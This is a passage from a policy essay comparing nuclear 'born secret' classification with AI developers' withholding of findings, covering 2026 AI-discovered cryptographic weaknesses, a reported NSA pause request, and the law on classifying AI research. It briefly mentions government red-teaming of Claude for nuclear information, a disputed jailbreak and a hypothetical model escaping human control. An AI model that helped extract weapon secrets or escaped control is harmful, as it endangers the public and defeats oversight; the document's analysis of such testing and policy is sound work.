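Scientists complained early on that they could not tell what the law allowed. The definition was broad and the government had declassified little, so a physicist could fear that any new finding was illegal to publish. Critics urged the Atomic Energy Commission to issue detailed lists of what was not restricted. The modern presumptions partly meet this request, but the 1997 working group found that most of the detailed guides on enrichment were themselves classified, so people without a clearance could not look up which information they were supposed to protect. The group recommended publishing general definitions of the core secrets.

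Critics also complain that nuclear secrecy has kept people from learning about dangers they were exposed to. In 1980 Aryeh Neier, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that officials could use the doctrine to suppress news of accidents. His examples included releases of plutonium from the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver, and two crashes of B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons, in North Carolina in 1961 and in Spain in 1966. *The Progressive* had made a similar argument in court.

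Current rules forbid officials to classify information that bears "solely" on health, safety or the environment. The ban doesn't cover records that also reveal something about a weapon or a production process. For example, the 1997 group describes how the department had to declassify some centrifuge information so that researchers could study workers' health, and how secrecy about which materials belonged to which programme complicated the cleanup of old plants.

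Secrecy can also delay the people it is meant to protect. Szilard had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, but in 1945 he told the Senate that wartime rules had kept American scientists from comparing what they knew. He said they could have realised in the autumn of 1940 that enough uranium-235 for a bomb was obtainable, but learned it only in 1941 from British scientists, who worked under looser rules. He thought the lost time had probably delayed the bomb until after the invasion of Europe. Szilard disliked the army's methods and may have exaggerated. His complaint also concerned rules inside a secret project, before the 1946 Act existed.

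### Did it slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The 1997 group thought that classification, together with export controls, had been "quite successful" at keeping American enrichment technology from other countries. The theory of isotope separation and some early designs were widely available, but every country that succeeded had needed a long national effort because it had to rediscover many practical details. Only eight countries had large enrichment capabilities.

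The group's best example is Iraq. The United States had declassified electromagnetic separation, a wartime method that most countries considered obsolete but that could still suit a government that did not care about cost. Many years later, Iraq used the published information in its secret weapons programme.

Quist similarly concludes that some of the information declassified from 1955 to 1978 helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 increased these worries. Officials had long believed that the law did not let them reclassify Restricted Data after releasing it, so in 1981 Congress allowed them to restrict some declassified information without reclassifying it.

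These examples support nuclear secrecy better than they support the born secret doctrine. Most of the information came from government laboratories, where ordinary classification would have protected it just as well. The doctrine adds protection only for work outside government, such as the centrifuge research that four companies abandoned in the 1960s. Stopping that research may have improved security, since the centrifuge is among the methods that worry officials most, but nobody knows what the companies would have discovered or published.

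Enrichment is also difficult and expensive, so the engineering could have slowed other countries as much as American secrecy did. The group, technical experts working for the Energy Department's review, did not separate the two effects. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1965 that science "cannot for long be kept under lock and key". He expected other countries to develop nuclear technology on their own, and wanted the United States to share peaceful uses in return for inspections. On that view, secrecy mainly delayed other countries, and its value depended on what governments did during the delay.

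## What happened when the NSA asked AI companies to hold back cryptographic findings?

In late 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked leading AI companies to pause their research on breaking encryption, according to several news reports. The agency breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's communications. It had tried to restrain civilian cryptographers before, in a dispute that began with a letter in 1977.

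### The voluntary review of the 1980s

Governments did most of the serious work on codes until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. It lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key, and much of the internet's security now depends on it.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published cryptography research, to warn that its members might be breaking the law. American export rules treated technical data about cryptography as munitions, so Meyer argued that researchers could need a licence to publish their work or present it to audiences that included foreigners. He wrote as an ordinary member of the society, but journalists soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his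 own.

Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, had papers to present at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman gave the talks himself. The government prosecuted nobody, and in 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that using the export rules to stop such publications would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

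Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director the same month as Meyer's letter, looked for another form of control. He suggested that the agency might need the kind of authority over cryptography that the Department of Energy had over atomic research, which would have made new ideas about codes secret as soon as anyone had them. Congress never granted that authority. Inman also talked to the researchers, and in 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a compromise in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold something, and they could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. The government had briefly placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978.

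The voluntary review lasted about a decade. By 1989 Merkle, then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption software. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reviewer passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it online. The government took no action against him. Like the physicists' pact of 1939, the review worked only while everyone who had the information agreed to keep quiet.

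### The attacks Anthropic published in July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, describes two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, neither of which endangered a system in use.

One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method of proving who sent a message. Its designers had built it to resist future quantum computers and entered it in a public NIST competition. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in such a grid would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid.

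Mythos found an attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

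In the second attack, Mythos targeted a shortened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher. The full AES-128 cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos attacked a version with seven. Cryptographers often study shortened versions to learn how much security margin the full cipher has.

The best earlier attacks built a huge table of intermediate results in advance and looked values up in it. At one stage they had to try 256 possible values. Mythos devised a mathematical fingerprint that comes out the same whichever of the 256 is correct, so an attacker doesn't have to try them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after further savings elsewhere the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor.

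The attack is still useless in practice because the attacker would have to get someone to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same secret key. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a million billion years.

The HAWK result was more significant than the AES attack. It eliminated a serious candidate for a standard, and anyone can check it by running the code against the smallest version of HAWK. The AES attack modestly improved on years of earlier work, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. HAWK is also a public-key scheme, and these are more exposed than ciphers like AES. They rest on a handful of mathematical problems with a convenient structure, which relatively few people have searched for weaknesses. Ciphers like AES have much less structure to exploit.

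Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June and shared advance copies of its work with government and industry. It then published full papers on both attacks, with demonstration code for HAWK and the model's reasoning for AES. Anthropic and academic partners also released a benchmark that measures how well models break ciphers. Anthropic postponed the details of several other attacks, including one on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, because it had not finished checking them, and hazard does not seem to have been a reason for the delay.

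The company wrote that researchers should consider how to react if a model later discovered a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and that academia, government and industry should help answer that question.

### Google DeepMind's RSA results

On November 6 Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA, a public-key system that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, both concern 1,024-bit keys, while modern systems almost always use at least 2,048 bits. The company's AI agents did the work under human guidance, with the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

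The first weakness concerns forged signatures. Many standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it, partly to make forgery harder. The agents found that padding no longer does this once the attacker controls about half of the padded block. Antipov (2026) reported in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the agents repeated an attack another group had carried out in September, using the equivalent of 391 years' work by one processor core instead of 1,380. Most of the saving came from better code.

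The attack would still be difficult to carry out because it needs about four billion requests to a signing device that accepts data chosen by the attacker. It produces a forged signature, not the secret key. Google DeepMind ran it against a software imitation of such a device.

After doing a large calculation that is reusable for many keys, an attacker could use the second weakness to find the prime factors of each additional key with about 30 times less computation. Nobody has yet implemented this method, and the figure comes from a mathematical model.

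Google DeepMind published a technical paper on each finding. Neither WATTBA nor Antipov mentions anything the company withheld, and there was little reason to withhold much. NIST has long ruled out new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, although it lets people verify old ones. Cryptographers practice on such retired systems because they can measure an attack without endangering many people.

Google had acted differently in March. Its quantum computing group worked out how to break elliptic curve cryptography, another public-key method, with a quantum computer about 20 times smaller than earlier estimates had required. *Google Builds a Quantum Attack on Crypto Encryption, But Won't Publish It* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the group refused to release the circuits, the instructions such a computer would follow. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the group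 had the circuits without revealing them. No existing quantum computer could run the attack, but most blockchains depend on elliptic curve cryptography.

### Rumours and the December warning

By the autumn, outsiders had begun to suspect that AI companies were withholding cryptographic results. In October Birch noted that the large collection of mathematics papers OpenAI had just posted included no cryptography, much as a Soviet physicist had once noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on the atomic nucleus.

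The suspicions grew in late November, when an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a page where 21 cryptography experts had announced a statement that had "not been published yet". People on social media speculated that a laboratory had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said on November 30 that it was examining this claim. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted only that the companies were holding back important discoveries and that some would break systems in use.

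In its public warning on December 2, the NSA told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the call. US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla brought forward their own moves to stronger encryption.

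Because no algorithm was named, people could not tell whether a rumour about RSA was true. But secrecy harmed defenders less than it would have with most software flaws. A company normally has to know about a flaw before it can repair it. In this case, an organisation could switch to existing standards without knowing which of its old algorithms was weak or why. The main disadvantage would have been not knowing which systems to replace first.

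### What the companies confirm

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that they were the source of the findings. The NSA had already briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. His remarks, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), are the closest thing to a public outside assessment.

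The two companies said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to both their commercial models and the ones their own staff use, to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement published by Anthropic does not mention an NSA request or a pause. It defends testing models for cryptographic ability by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It refers to this testing in the present tense, which fits poorly with reports that the research had stopped.

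### Who paused?

Those reports rely on anonymous sources. On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that the agency had made the request some weeks before that report, and before the November rumours began, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

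Two more accounts appeared over the next few days. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing the matter privately with the administration since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 7, Geo News in Pakistan ran a Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which named Google as a third company that had paused and gave approximate dates.

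| Account | Whom the government asked | Who paused |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, as told by Faisal and Geo News | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both |
| VandeHei | "The labs", in an account of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Unclear whether all did |
| Reuters, in Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | All three: Anthropic since October, Google in November |
| Joint statement | No mention of a request | No mention of a pause |

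These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If a company stopped most of its work but kept a small team going, one source could call that a pause and another could doubt that the company had complied. It is also unclear whether Google stopped before or after it published its RSA papers in the same month.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the government's role. In a podcast on December 6, he called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He did not say that OpenAI had stopped anything.

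The NSA's request was reportedly voluntary, like its review of papers in the 1980s. But in 2026 it needed the cooperation of only three companies, whereas in the 1980s it was dealing with academics at many universities. A company may also find a request harder to refuse than a professor would. In June the US government had cut off access to one of Anthropic's models over a disputed jailbreak.

### Why the companies published some findings and withheld others

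Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully explained why the later findings needed more secrecy than the July ones, but the year's results suggest that companies withhold an attack when people still depend on the system it would break.

| Finding in 2026 | Do people depend on the system? | What the company published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March: elliptic curves | Yes, though no existing quantum computer could run the attack | Its estimate and a zero-knowledge proof | The circuits |
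| Anthropic, July: HAWK | No, it was a candidate | The full attack, with code | Nothing reported |
| Anthropic, July: seven-round AES | No, the real cipher has at least ten rounds | The full attack, with the model's reasoning | Nothing reported |
| Google DeepMind, November: 1,024-bit RSA | Only some outdated systems | Two technical papers | Nothing reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December | Yes | That the weaknesses exist, and that NIST's post-quantum standards are safe | The methods, the algorithms and the exact dates |

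Publishing the HAWK finding also remedied the problem. NIST holds its competitions in public so that people will attack the candidates before anyone relies on them, and HAWK's designers could withdraw it within months. The December weaknesses, however, are in systems that organisations will take years to replace.

Some people would remain exposed even after the old encryption was fully replaced, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it can read them. Medical records or diplomatic cables intercepted in 2025 will stay under the old encryption whatever their owners do now. This is a reason to keep a method secret well after most systems have switched, although the companies have not said they are relying on this argument.

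Anthropic still published some cryptography research. In November it privately shared some findings about lattices, the kind of mathematics behind HAWK and several post-quantum standards (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*). By early December it had released papers on them. According to the joint statement, the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to these papers.

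Anthropic also consulted officials before publishing in July, so the government's involvement alone does not explain the difference. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would have withheld the later methods without the NSA's request, though Anthropic's question in July suggests that it was at least prepared to.

### The restrictions under consideration

According to Reuters sources cited by Geo News, the NSA has shown AI companies proposed rules. People in the industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptographic work. Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

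The clearance rule would be the most disruptive. Governments often require clearances for staff who work on secret contracts but have rarely required them for theoretical science. AI companies employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve the work for Americans. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

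Limits on commercial users would be easier to introduce, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already adding such safeguards. But these limits are difficult to apply because testing a cipher means attacking it, so an engineer who asks a model to break the encryption in her own company's product makes the same request as a thief would.

Seeing the findings first would let the NSA warn defenders early. But the NSA also breaks codes, and might prefer to exploit the weaknesses. The December warning counts somewhat against this suspicion, because in it the agency urged everyone to adopt standards that would close the weaknesses. Reports that the NSA already scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows will not reassure its critics.

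Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The government's last attempt at controls on this scale partly supports his view. In the 1990s it tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption programs, and eventually gave up. But those programs were finished products that anyone could copy, while the new findings came from unreleased models in a few well-guarded companies. The findings are therefore easier to contain, at least until other companies have models as good.

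### Should the research itself stop?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, was the most prominent critic of slowing research, but she did not object to withholding methods and supported careful disclosure. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), which she published in the week of the warning, argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If adversaries are going to find the same weaknesses, a country that stops looking will learn about them later than it could have, and possibly from an attack.

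Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement, and their own experience supports it, since each found weaknesses independently. Her argument does not imply that they should publish the methods, and she did not say they should.

VandeHei reports that some in the intelligence agencies feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, so the government would be relying on precautions it does not control. Keeping a paper unpublished does not stop a thief who is already inside a company's network, but pausing the work leaves less to steal.

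Whether a pause helps therefore depends largely on how an adversary is more likely to get the information. If theft is the main danger, a pause could help defenders, provided they use the time to replace weak systems. If other countries are close to making the discoveries themselves, a pause mostly holds back the people who would have warned defenders. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up roughly two-thirds of the lead. However, the 90 days refer to models' general abilities, and a country could be further behind, or ahead, in cryptography.

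Better security would address the risk of theft without ending the research. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have strengthened their security, and the NSA's reported plan for a small team under its supervision would also leave fewer people and computers for a spy to target. The team could keep looking for weaknesses while the rest of the company avoided that work. It would need enough people to check what the models find. Checking a single attack on seven rounds of AES took two researchers most of a month.

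## How close is developers' withholding to the born secret doctrine?

In 1946 Congress made nuclear weapons information secret for everyone in the United States, including anyone who discovered it later. An AI company decides case by case whether to withhold a finding, and its decision binds only its own staff and people who have agreed to keep it secret.

| | Born secret doctrine | A developer's withholding |
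|---|---|---|
| What triggers secrecy | The subject: nuclear weapons, or making and using special nuclear material | The company's judgement that publication could help someone cause harm |
| Who has to keep quiet | Everyone | Staff, contractors and others who have signed an agreement |
| Are independent discoverers covered? | Yes | No |
| Penalty | Up to life in prison | Usually dismissal or a lawsuit, though stealing trade secrets can also be a crime |
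| How secrecy ends | The government declassifies the information | The company publishes it, or somebody else does |
| Where an objector can appeal | To officials in the Department of Energy | Usually nowhere outside the company |

The main similarity is that both practices keep information secret before the public can assess it. The Energy Department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, tell officials to presume that new information within the legal definition is secret until they have examined it. AI companies also keep a finding to themselves while they decide what to do with it, and outsiders hear about it after the decision, if at all, and without the evidence. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer whom Quist quotes, thought the words "born classified" gave people in his profession "unanswerable authority". A company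 that calls a passage hazardous has some of that authority, because critics who have not read the passage cannot show that it was harmless.

The main difference is that the born secret doctrine also binds people who never agreed to secrecy. OpenAI could keep its own staff from publishing GPT-2, but it could not stop the two Brown University students who built a copy and put it online. If language models had been born secret, the students would have needed the government's permission. The same limit applies to the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, and a university team that found them next month could publish them without breaking any promise to either company. Trade secret law would not help the companies, since it allows independent discovery.

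A company loses control of a withheld AI method once it leaks online, but nuclear information can remain Restricted Data even after newspapers publish it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify the information, and people with access to it are not allowed to confirm whether a published account is correct.

The nuclear regime is much harsher, but it gives objectors more formal rights. People with access to a secret they consider unnecessary can challenge it without fear of retaliation, and can appeal if they get no answer within 180 days. Officials who misclassify information, even through negligence, risk sanctions. The Energy Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years. Members of the public can ask it to declassify a document and appeal if it refuses (Code of Federal Regulations, *How does a person submit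 an appeal if DOE withholds classified information*). The department handles these appeals itself, so they are hardly independent. AI developers seldom offer outsiders even an internal appeal. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers justify redactions in the documents it requires, but a researcher who disagrees has no right to a second opinion.

### Nuclear tests of AI models

The two regimes overlap when someone tests whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon. Only a person who knows the secrets can reliably tell whether the model's answers are correct, and in the United States that person needs a government clearance. Anthropic has written that the risk is difficult for a private company to evaluate alone because the information is sensitive.

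In April 2024 experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether they could get Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

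After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said the list was prepared at a classification level its own team could see. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing and that Anthropic had begun using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic by August 2025.

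The companies and agencies involved in such work can describe a defence like this fairly freely, but they have less freedom to describe what the model revealed. If a tester gets a model to explain part of a weapon correctly, the transcript may itself be Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who wants to publish material that might contain such data must have the Energy Department review it first. A tester may not be able to tell the model's developers which answers were right, because that would disclose the secret to people without clearances.

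A gap in the nuclear part of a system card can therefore have a different cause from a gap in the biological part, because the developer may have had no choice about the nuclear details. Readers cannot tell unless the developer says so, which it could usually do without revealing anything secret. Another partial solution comes from the department's rules, which describe putting secret passages in a classified addendum and publishing the rest. Developers could do this with system cards and let cleared officials read the addendum.

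Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called Anthropic's promise security theatre, arguing that a model is only as good as its training data. According to the institute, the classifier has nothing to guard if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her point is reasonable, but it does not settle the question, because Howard Morland worked out the main ideas behind the hydrogen bomb without access to secrets. Whether Claude can do the same is an empirical question, and the people best placed to answer it may not publish the answer.

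This arrangement also depends on good relations with the government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of that technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic would struggle to replace the government in testing its models for nuclear risks, whereas it can hire other experts to test them in biology or cybersecurity.

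Other models already run inside the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos uses OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. In June, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. Anything a model produces from such data on these machines belongs to a government programme, so ordinary classification would cover it even without the born secret doctrine.

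The government has begun to use secret tests outside the nuclear field too. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. Officials ask developers of models above a classified threshold to give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to the first trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the public has no definition of the models covered. A developer might know that its model was above the threshold but be unable to publish what the threshold was.

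### Could a model itself be born secret?

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI models. The Act covers information regardless of who creates it or how. If a model writes instructions for a nuclear bomb, the developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources. Zhang and Henderson rely on the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that a new combination of public facts can be secret.

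The Energy Department's rules support them on this point. Officials may classify a combination of unclassified facts if the combination reveals a secret. They may also classify a large collection of unclassified facts if its selection or completeness adds enough value. Language models are good at producing both combinations and collections of this kind.

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the filters. If someone can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, then the weights, or the part of them that holds the secrets, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there.

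This distinction makes practical sense, but it is harder to justify from the statute. The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, so the same weights should have the same status with or without a filter. If the weights of a closed model were Restricted Data, engineers without clearances would be handling them illegally every day. Classifying only the dangerous part would also be difficult, because researchers usually cannot identify which weights store a given fact.

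The Act's intent requirements limit the argument further. They affect whether sharing Restricted Data is a serious crime, but not whether information counts as Restricted Data. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to expect either result. A company that releases a model for programmers and students plainly has neither aim.

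For the second, Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings could count against them. They quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic recalled its earlier warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and said models were now substantially closer to posing them. They also observe that once Robert Warren, the judge in the *Progressive* case, had decided the article was potentially harmful, he seemed to assume that the magazine had reason to expect harm.

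General warnings are fairly weak evidence, however. A company can expect models to become dangerous within a few years without having reason to think that its current model contains a weapon secret. Warren was also deciding whether to pause publication until a trial, and a jury in a criminal case would presumably want more proof. Even for an injunction, the government would have to persuade a judge that the developer was about to break the Act.

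The case against a developer would be much stronger if a government tester had told the company that its model gave out Restricted Data, because the company could then hardly claim that it had no reason to expect harm from publishing the weights. Developers that have worked for the government face an additional risk, because the Act's lesser offence covers current and former contractors and requires no expectation of harm. The Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025.

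On this reading, careful companies would face the most legal risk, because a developer that asks the government to test its model may learn something that makes release a crime, while one that never asks can truthfully say it did not know. Zhang and Henderson's main recommendations would reduce this problem. Under them, the government would publish clear thresholds and guidance and give smaller developers a regular way to get a model checked, since private conversations with officials work for only a handful of large companies. The checks would cover open models and AI systems that could do enough research by themselves to reconstruct a secret.

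A surprise prosecution is unlikely for now, because the department's rules require the secretary or deputy secretary to first classify the private information in writing. Neither could sensibly do this for every answer a model might give, but they could more easily do it for one set of weights after a test had shown what the weights contained.

Zhang and Henderson also think the Atomic Energy Act may give the federal government sole authority over the spread of nuclear information, in which case courts could strike down the nuclear part of a state law like California's SB 1047. That bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which never became law, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models had helped to create. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, is less vulnerable to such a challenge because it mostly requires developers to publish documents,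 and lets them redact whatever other laws require them to keep secret.

### A law to classify AI research

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so it could not be used to keep a dangerous training method or a biological finding secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI research. Alex Mark, who works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, are both sympathetic to strict controls on AI, which makes their account of the legal obstacles more convincing.

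They expect courts to treat much AI research as speech. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about the export rules that Joseph Meyer had invoked against cryptographers in 1977. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption algorithm, Snuffle, and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it, but the rules required a licence. Bernstein argued that the rules stopped him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online, and a federal district court agreed with him that his code was speech.

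Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* narrowly. In their view, the First Amendment protected Bernstein's code because he used it to communicate with other researchers, and the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only machines read. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the model's weights, because people don't discuss ideas by exchanging billions of numbers. *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

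If they are right about weights, it would be easier for the government to stop a company from uploading an open model than it was to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article. A written explanation of how to build the same model would have stronger protection than the model, even though most people who want to misuse a model would rather have the finished product. The explanation would also be useful to everyone who wants to understand or criticise the technology, which is much of the reason for protecting speech.

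Enforcing a law that classified AI research would mean forbidding people to publish what they had written, which lawyers call a classic prior restraint. Classifying a paper would not be enough to stop its publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the documents were already classified, but the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers from publishing them, and it lost.

To win such a case, the government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A general appeal to national security is not enough. Suppose a researcher wants to publish a method that makes training ten times cheaper, and the government fears that somebody will use it to build a model that escapes human control. That harm might well be irreparable, but it is not direct or immediate, since someone would first have to train the model, and the model would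 then have to behave in ways that experts still disagree about.

Mark and Scher consider the lack of evidence the greatest weakness of any such law. Everyone in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas in 2025 AI had not caused any comparable destruction. The findings that AI companies withheld in 2026 would give the government a better case, because a working attack on a cipher that people rely on could do damage directly and soon after publication. Officials said in December that they saw no immediate, widespread threat from the weaknesses, but the methods were still secret then, and a judge would want to know what would happen once they were public.

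Prosecuting people after they publish is a difficult alternative because a trial can confirm the leaked information or force prosecutors to reveal more of it. Agencies therefore often prefer to discipline the person quietly. When prosecutors bring cases over nuclear secrets, they often use the Espionage Act instead of the Atomic Energy Act. They did so in 2008 when they charged Ben-Ami Kadish with spying for Israel, although the documents he had shared included Restricted Data.

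Mark and Scher think licensing would survive in court more easily than classification. The government could require approval before a company releases a model if it set clear standards, decided promptly, bore the burden of justifying a refusal and let the company appeal in court. Even if judges treated the safety tests as limits on speech, the government would need only a compelling interest and a narrow rule, not proof of immediate damage. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

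Congress would have to act in either case, because no existing law clearly lets an agency classify AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022, when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not restructure the electricity market under a general power to limit emissions. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The president can use the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, but Congress did not write it to keep information from the public.

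In June 2026 the government restricted access to two AI models without a new law. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone in response, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

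This weakens Mark and Scher's claim that only Congress can authorise restrictions on access to a model. Their claim about research still looks sound, because the Commerce Department restricted a product, not the publication of a paper. *Bernstein* suggests that it would have had more trouble restricting a paper, and Mark and Scher note that export controls, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, do not reach academic research. Executive Order 14409 also fits their analysis, because it asks developers for early access without compelling them to give it. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the NSA could enforce its proposed rules on cryptographic research without a new law.

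A new law would also have to let officials work faster than usual. A major federal regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in a second review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. An exemption would keep the rules up to date, but it would also remove most of outsiders' chances to object before secrecy begins.

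### Plutonium and computers

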